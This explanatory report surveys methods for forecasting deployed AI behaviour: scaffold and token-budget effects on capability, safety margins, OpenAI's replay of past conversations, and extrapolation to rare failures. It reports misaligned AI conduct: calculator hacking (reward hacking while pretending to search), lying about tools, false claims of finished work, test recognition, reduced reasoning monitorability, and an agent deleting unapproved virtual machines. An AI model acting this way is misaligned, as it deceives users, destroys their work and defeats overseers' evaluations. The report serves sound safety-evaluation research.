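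These results conflict less than they seem to. METR compared good scaffolds with each other and measured only success, while Gundlach and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with one particular general scaffold and also measured cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found both patterns in the same experiment. Changing the scaffold altered a model's pass rate by at most 8 percentage points but altered the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40 times. For a competent coding agent, a better scaffold may therefore lower the price of tasks more than it expands the range of tasks the agent can do, though a lower price can still change the mix of uses.

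Stronger models may also benefit less from elaborate scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared a scaffold that searches through many possible solutions to machine-learning problems with a plain one that runs a single session. Weaker models did better with the elaborate scaffold, but as models became more capable, the plain one matched or beat it. The researchers suggest that training on coding-agent work has already taught strong models to do what the scaffold used to do for them.

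Training cannot always replace a scaffold, however. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) recorded a model's work inside a scaffold and trained a second model of the same class on the records. The second model did significantly worse than the original model with its scaffold. The paper attributes the gap to a limit on what a model can compute in one pass. Suppose a model can determine only whether two stations are directly linked. A scaffold that calls it repeatedly and keeps a list can find out whether any route joins two distant stations, but a model answering in one pass has only a fixed number of steps to do so. The proof of this limit relies on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A larger model, an easier task or a longer chain of thought narrows the gap, which may be why strong reasoning models benefit less from elaborate scaffolds.

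A forecaster also needs to know whether an enhancement brings out an ability or creates one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliably produce behaviours it can already reach, and creation as expanding the set of behaviours it can reach. A developer that samples enough answers before release might see an ability that someone could later elicit, but it cannot see one that depends on a tool or further training that doesn't exist yet.

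### Larger computation budgets

A user can also improve a system by letting it work for longer. To control costs, evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, so their results can understate what it would achieve with a larger budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. A run at the full budget cost only about $10 on average.

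Later work by AISI found similar effects outside cybersecurity. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. A budget of up to 5 million tokens raised performance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, by about 22%. But The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that every model stopped improving within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and an agent giving medical advice gets no such feedback.

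Performance on software tasks may also stop improving at higher token budgets. METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and its time horizon barely changed. This fits AISI's finding if most of the benefit on such tasks comes below about 10 million tokens, although the two organisations used different tasks and models.

Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. According to The Decoder, one recent model's time horizon on AISI's tests rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Because newer models gained more from the extra tokens, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. A forecaster who extrapolates from tests with small token budgets could therefore underestimate both what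 a system can do now and how quickly later systems will improve.

AISI still limits some tests to a small budget of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. However, the limit understates their abilities. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

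In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) describes two ways to report such results: the score at a fixed level of spending, or the score at the point where further spending adds little. A fixed level suits comparisons between models. For a deployment forecast, the developer needs the score at the budgets its users can afford, including a well-funded attacker's budget when forecasting misuse.

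Researchers can roughly convert the compute used to run a model into training compute. MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute per task to perform equally well. If that rate held for AISI's tests, the increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would have a compute-equivalent gain of about 8.5. But MIRI found that the rate varies between tasks, so any single conversion rate is only a rough guide.

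### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, the choice of scaffold made a very large difference to GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested Astra with two scaffolds. Its standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses context management that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long.

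ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These are the best scores with each scaffold, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The table compares the scaffolds at the same settings and rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
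|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. It also cost less at every setting. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard scaffold at maximum effort.

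Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed old messages. The official scaffold had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold had also dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

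Whether the Provider Adapter counts as an enhancement depends on the baseline. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard scaffold removes a feature that most OpenAI users already have. ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold to compare models from different companies on equal terms. For a forecast of ChatGPT, the Provider Adapter is closer to the system people will use.

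Comparing one model's score on one scaffold with another model's score on the other makes progress between models look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warned about a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score used the Provider Adapter scaffold, while Sol's used the standard one. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%.

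ARC Prize also tried Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that modelled the movements of patrols. A developer that lists the tools it supplied may therefore miss some that its system will use.

### The safety margin

Davidson and colleagues advise developers to treat a measured capability as a lower bound, because someone may improve the system after release. They suggest leaving a "safety buffer" by restricting a system when it reaches some level below the one the developer considers dangerous, so that it stays below the dangerous level even after later enhancements.

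Compute-equivalent gain offers a way to set the margin. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds *b* points to a score, then

$$\text{action level} = \text{dangerous level} - b \times \log_{10}(\text{expected gain})$$

Suppose that a score of 60% marks dangerous skill and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. If the developer expects a later enhancement with a gain of 5, it should act when the model scores 53%, or 47% if the expected gain is 20. If both enhancements arrived and their gains multiplied, the combined gain would be 100, so the developer should act at 40%.

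The gains probably don't multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when several enhancements improve the same task, but they had too little data to measure them. In one of their examples, the makers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six techniques one after another to a version with 1 billion parameters, and its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques accounted for most of the rise, and the rate fell slightly after three of the others were added. If returns diminish in the invented example too, the right action level is between 40% and 47%.

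Most gains are also narrow, so it makes more sense to set a separate margin for each dangerous ability than to use one margin for everything. A developer that delays a whole system because some enhancement might appear could withhold many harmless uses to prevent an improvement that never comes. But a narrow gain can still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite an agent that combined GPT-4 with laboratory equipment and synthesised several chemicals. AISI's results suggest a wide margin for hacking, where agents can test their own attacks and extra computation keeps helping.

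No experiment gives a single correct size for the margin. A developer that has already tested its model with the best scaffolds and a large budget can justify a smaller one, because fewer cheap improvements remain for others to find. This testing has to come before the developer sets the margin, because it can remove the need for a very wide one. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differ by 45 points, and a margin wide enough to cover that gap would restrict almost any useful system.

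Lowering the pass mark cannot replace this testing either. Under Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, a model passed a dangerous-capability task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. With 2 million tokens, that model would fail even with Anthropic's 10% pass mark.

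Developers still have to decide when to stop looking for improvements. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but says that a model can always be improved further and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. It cites a case in which two researchers used tools, chain of thought and other techniques to raise scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, so anyone relying on the original scores would have needed an enormous safety margin.

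The margin also depends on how much control the developer keeps. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer may need a smaller margin if it monitors use through its API and can block risky enhancements. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so its margin has to cover everything that anyone might add for as long as people use the model. A hosted model needs a margin only until the next test, though the developer's own updates can use it up. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one under the same name. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

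Some developers give little detail about how they allow for such changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 25% for explaining how its capability assessments account for post-training enhancements. The company said it tests models with the tools and scaffolds available to likely attackers and considers how AI systems doing AI research might produce new enhancements. The reviewers praised the second point but wanted to know how the company accounted for it. They also wanted more detail on reasoning models, which users can often improve by paying for more computation.

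### Whether anyone will use the new capability

All these experiments measure what a system can do when a researcher sets it a task, so they cannot show whether anyone will use the new capability. In terms of the formula for expected cases, they can show that a use has become possible, but they give no estimate of its share.

Cost partly indicates whether people will use an enhancement. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $200. A company looking for flaws in its own software might pay that, but a student with a coding exercise would not. An enhancement such as LATS, which needed about 80 times as much computation, could therefore score well on a benchmark but attract few users, while one that makes existing work 40 times cheaper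 might attract many new users even if it hardly changes the score.

People may not use a capability even if it is cheap and reliable. They have to know about it, want the result, and trust the system enough to hand over the work. An attacker also needs a target, and real targets may have active defenders, which AISI's simulated networks did not. A developer can add defenders to the next simulation, but a simulation can't measure how many people would want to attack.

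## Replaying past conversations and extrapolating to rare failures

People's conversations with the previous model are a good indication of what they will ask the next one to do. In its deployment simulation, OpenAI replays those conversations with the new model before release and counts how often the model misbehaves.

A developer's usual safety tests mostly contain prompts that somebody wrote or selected because they were difficult, so they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model that fails on 5% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary conversation in a thousand or one in a million. The tests also cover only the problems their designers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

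### The five steps

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and record how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
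5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user discussed a household budget with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to look up an interest rate. The simulation keeps the conversation up to that request, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, but has GPT-5.4 write a new answer to the request. The simulation ends there. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But a single reply may still be a weak test of behaviour that develops over many turns, such as encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the chatbot.

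The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI left out users who had not agreed to let it use their data to improve its models, as well as enterprise accounts, API traffic, its coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary chat, not coding agents or the products that outside companies build.

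The researchers tracked twenty behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were kinds of misalignment, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. GPT-5 graded every reply, so each "behaviour rate" is the rate at which GPT-5 flagged that behaviour.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

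### Direction and size of the changes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes in rate across the three new releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the older test in 7 (54%). Across all twenty behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes at least that large. For the nine kinds of content, the simulation was less accurate when small changes were included, with 20 of the 27 correct, compared with 16 for the older test.

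Three of the six errors that the older test, Challenging Prompts, made on the large changes concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the older test 7 out of 10, a small difference in a small sample. But the cases do show a weakness of the older test, which failed to predict that the rate of extremist content would rise from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1.

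The simulation also estimates the rates themselves. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but reusing the last release's rates would probably give a high correlation too, because fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content in one release after another.

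The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
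| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. For fabricated facts, the simulation's forecast was much less accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same.

Over all twenty behaviours, the simulation did not beat that guess. It was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count:

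$$\text{loss} = -\frac{K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies checked and *K* is the number of cases among them. Under this formula, errors on common behaviours count for more than errors on rare ones, so a few behaviours dominated the total. The simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

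The result of this comparison also depended on a copying error. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "same as last time" guess look worse than it was. The simulation's average was better than that guess's with the wrong figure but worse after the correction, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts for 6 of the 9 behaviours that both covered. But the researchers corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory. The forecasts registered before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either alternative.

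A forecast that rates will stay the same can never warn a developer of a change, which is the warning the developer needs most. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The developer cannot know in advance how much a behaviour's rate will change, so it cannot use the size of the change to choose between the two methods.

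### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The study's best success and worst failure both involved calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, meaning behavior that earned reward in training but that the developers did not intend. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. Their automated search found it when they used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, so the method would have revealed the problem before release.

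The researchers consider this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. They also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the search catches every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and there are at most ten new kinds to find, it is unlikely that any new kind occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 conversations.

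The simulation badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would show this behaviour. It predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that replay the model and the conversations match real use, so any difference from the real rate must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The whole error then splits into two factors:

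$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \frac{\text{GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{GPT-5.4 on its own conversations}} \times \frac{\text{GPT-5.4 on its own conversations}}{\text{actual rate}}$$

The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out. If using old conversations doubled a rate and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

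The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this. The error from using old conversations is harder to fix, although later analysis suggested that OpenAI could reduce it by sampling only from the most recent weeks.

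### New abilities and tools

The small error from replaying old conversations comes from consecutive models, a few months apart, that people used in much the same way. It therefore gives no evidence about step changes in what a model can do, as Williams and colleagues caution.

For example, if a developer replays conversations from before the launch of ChatGPT's email plugin, the simulated rate of unwanted emails will be close to zero, because almost nobody asked the system to send an email. The developer could add the plugin to the simulation and replay conversations in which people asked for a draft, but it would have to guess how many of those people would have let the system send the email.

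The method therefore works best when a new model replaces an old one in a product that otherwise stays the same. Even then, only records of real use can show how fast people's requests change.

### Models that recognise a test

Replayed conversations also have the advantage of looking like real use. The researchers gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 a set of transcripts and asked whether each came from a real user or an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and 99–100% of those from six groups of conventional tests. Their reasoning suggested they mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they mislabelled involved schoolwork or people trying out the model's abilities.

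The researchers also looked for signs of awareness in GPT-5.2's reasoning. It reasoned about how someone might be judging or overseeing it 0.12% of the time in real conversations and between 62% and 76% of the time in conventional alignment tests. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

All of these results come from GPT-5.2, and later models appear to notice tests more often. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests much less informative. Simulation should be less affected, because real conversations contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

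However, a grader often needs to read a model's private reasoning to detect misalignment. An invented fact looks like an honest mistake unless the reasoning identifies it as false. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI says that the model's monitorability, which is how much an observer can learn from its reasoning, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tomek Korbak, a core contributor to the deployment simulation study, told people he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to Transformer. If a grader misses the same cases before and after release, the forecast will match the later measurement and look well calibrated, but both will be too low.

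### Simulated tools

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. By the time of the replay, many of those files and services have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as a leak of private data.

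OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical tool call can get an identical response
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
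- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real rates.

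The team had adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds using the same kind of judge, so a different judge might have detected more. The record of the original task also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently from the old one, which would happen more often after a large jump in ability. The tool simulator therefore has the same weakness as the chat simulation.

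### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot normally see a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

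Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When used to predict which of two models would show less of a given behaviour, WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat forecasts are too inaccurate to support a decision about a single behaviour, but an auditor could use them to find out roughly which problems are common.

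Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When the grader could not read it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

These figures may overstate how well the approach works, because WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models and the researchers tested it on newer OpenAI models. The study doesn't show whether WildChat would work as well for another company's chatbot. WildChat also contains no modern agent tasks, and agents now pose some of the more serious risks.

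### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since included such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 might violate the company's harassment policy. This estimate was for the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower rates in ChatGPT, where other safeguards also apply. The company called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

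OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts, including that one, with real rates because it had changed its simulation so much. The harassment figures show how large the changes were. The new forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, harassment was not among the behaviours that changed significantly, so most of the drop probably came from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

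A developer can avoid this by keeping the old graders and software until it has checked the forecasts that relied on them. OpenAI has promised to prioritize such checks in future system cards.

The GPT-5.6 card reports how closely the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This comparison tests the simulated environment but does not measure error from changes in what people ask.

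To forecast changes, OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which removes any bias that affects both equally. In the earlier study, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both rates were too low, but applying the small proportional drop between them to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have given a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. That is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5.

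OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer disallowed responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have finished work. Its test for a significant change would give a false alarm up to 10% of the time, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. If it tested twenty behaviours and none had changed, about two would probably still appear to have changed. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation, but this is reassuring only if the new environment has fixed the fault that hid most of it in GPT-5.4.

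OpenAI was able to check its forecast for coding agents. It had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When its employees began using the model, OpenAI monitored that use and found increases similar in size to those it had predicted, although the absolute rates stayed low. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, ended the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes.

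This was an easier forecast than one for a public release. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI already had a sample of how people would use the new model. The simulated tools were also less convincing to the judge than in the earlier study. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time, down from 49.5%. A better judge could explain this drop as easily as a worse simulation could.

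### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic simulation will miss failures that are rare enough. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The chance rises to 63% with 10 million simulated conversations and to 95% with 30 million. A system with 100 million conversations a month would produce about ten such failures every month.

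For the same reason, finding no failures is only limited evidence that a system is safe. If a developer checks *n* conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, or 300 failures a month in a system that handles 100 million conversations a month. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

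Larger samples also require a more accurate grader. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. A million replies will then produce about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.1 instances of a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Someone would have to read about a hundred false alarms for each real failure.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. Suppose that a failure occurs in one in 10 million conversations, and that 90% of these failures occur in just 1% of conversations, such as those about a particular medicine. Within that 1% the rate is 9 per million, so a developer that replays a million of these conversations should see about nine failures. It then multiplies the rate by 1% to estimate the rate for all use. However, the developer has to know which conversations are risky, and it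 needs about 100 million past conversations to find a million of them. Oversampling old conversations also will not reveal a danger created by a new tool.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it will show a given behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. A test that collects one reply per query would almost certainly record this query as safe.

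Elicitation probabilities let a developer distinguish queries that nearly always get a safe reply from queries that never get anything else. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, and the highest score among *n* queries then follows approximately a straight line:

$$-\ln(-\ln p) = a + b\ln n$$

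Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three distributions, and the straight line corresponds to the Gumbel distribution. The researchers give an argument for expecting this distribution in language models, but they rely mainly on how well it fits.

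In an invented example, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability *p* of 0.1% in a test of 100 queries and 1% in a test of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the riskiest query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

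Assuming that the probability would keep growing tenfold would have led to a prediction of 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 1,000% at a million, whereas the Gumbel line can never go above 100%.

The total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. On the line in this example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries produces a bad reply only about one time in eight. But if users send each query once, the riskiest thousand should produce about five bad replies, so at least one is almost certain. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that many small probabilities added up to a large one.

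The researchers tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 topics about dangerous chemical and biological agents, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers then measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a specific harmful answer. They used a small group of queries to forecast the results for a much larger group, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

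In tests on the single riskiest query, 72% of the Gumbel method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is already a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The direction of the error matters as much for safety as its size, because a low forecast may lead a developer to release a system that it should have held back.

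The Gumbel method had a much larger advantage in forecasting how many queries would be reliably dangerous, such as those that work more than half the time. Its typical error was a factor of 6 or 7, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands.

A model can give the same harmful information in many ways, so looking for one specific answer misses the others. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues collected hundreds of complete replies to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. This method is closer to real misuse, but it takes much more compute because the developer has to generate every reply.

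The researchers also tried the method on ordinary instructions. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how often each prompt led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model would do with real tools.

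Because the line depends on only ten queries, chance differences in the test set can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries in the example had an elicitation probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 4%, while a probability of 2% would raise it to 29%. The published method gives no uncertainty range, so a developer should repeat it on several test sets before relying on it.

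The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to the billions of queries that popular systems receive, but checking this would require generating that many.

The method's most important assumption is that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. It can forecast what happens when people send more queries of the same kind, but not when they send different ones. For ordinary use, a developer could come close to meeting this assumption by drawing its test queries from past conversations, as deployment simulation does. It would then have to choose how to divide its computation. With a million replies, it could sample one reply for each of a million conversations, which suits the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, or a thousand replies for each of a thousand conversations, which suits the Gumbel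 fit.

The forecast assumes that queries after release will resemble those in the test. This is less likely to hold for attackers, because they change their queries when the first ones fail. Once an attacker finds a query that works and shares it, thousands of people may send it within days. The forecast will then be too low, even if the fitted line matched the test results well.

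## Records of how people use deployed systems

Replaying old conversations works badly once people start asking for different things, and usage records are the most direct evidence of how fast their requests change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published studies of their own logs. These studies show how much people use the systems and what they use them for, and they cover enough time to check an early forecast of which jobs AI could affect.

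### From conversations to a use mix

A company usually samples conversations, has a language model sort them into categories, and publishes totals only for groups large enough to protect privacy. Each step adds its own errors.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. With that many messages, the standard error for a share near 50% is only about 0.05 percentage points. The study's exclusions matter far more than this sampling error. They left out business accounts, logged-out users, users who gave an age under 18, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Because banned accounts are missing, including any banned for running scams, these records are a poor basis for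 forecasting misuse.

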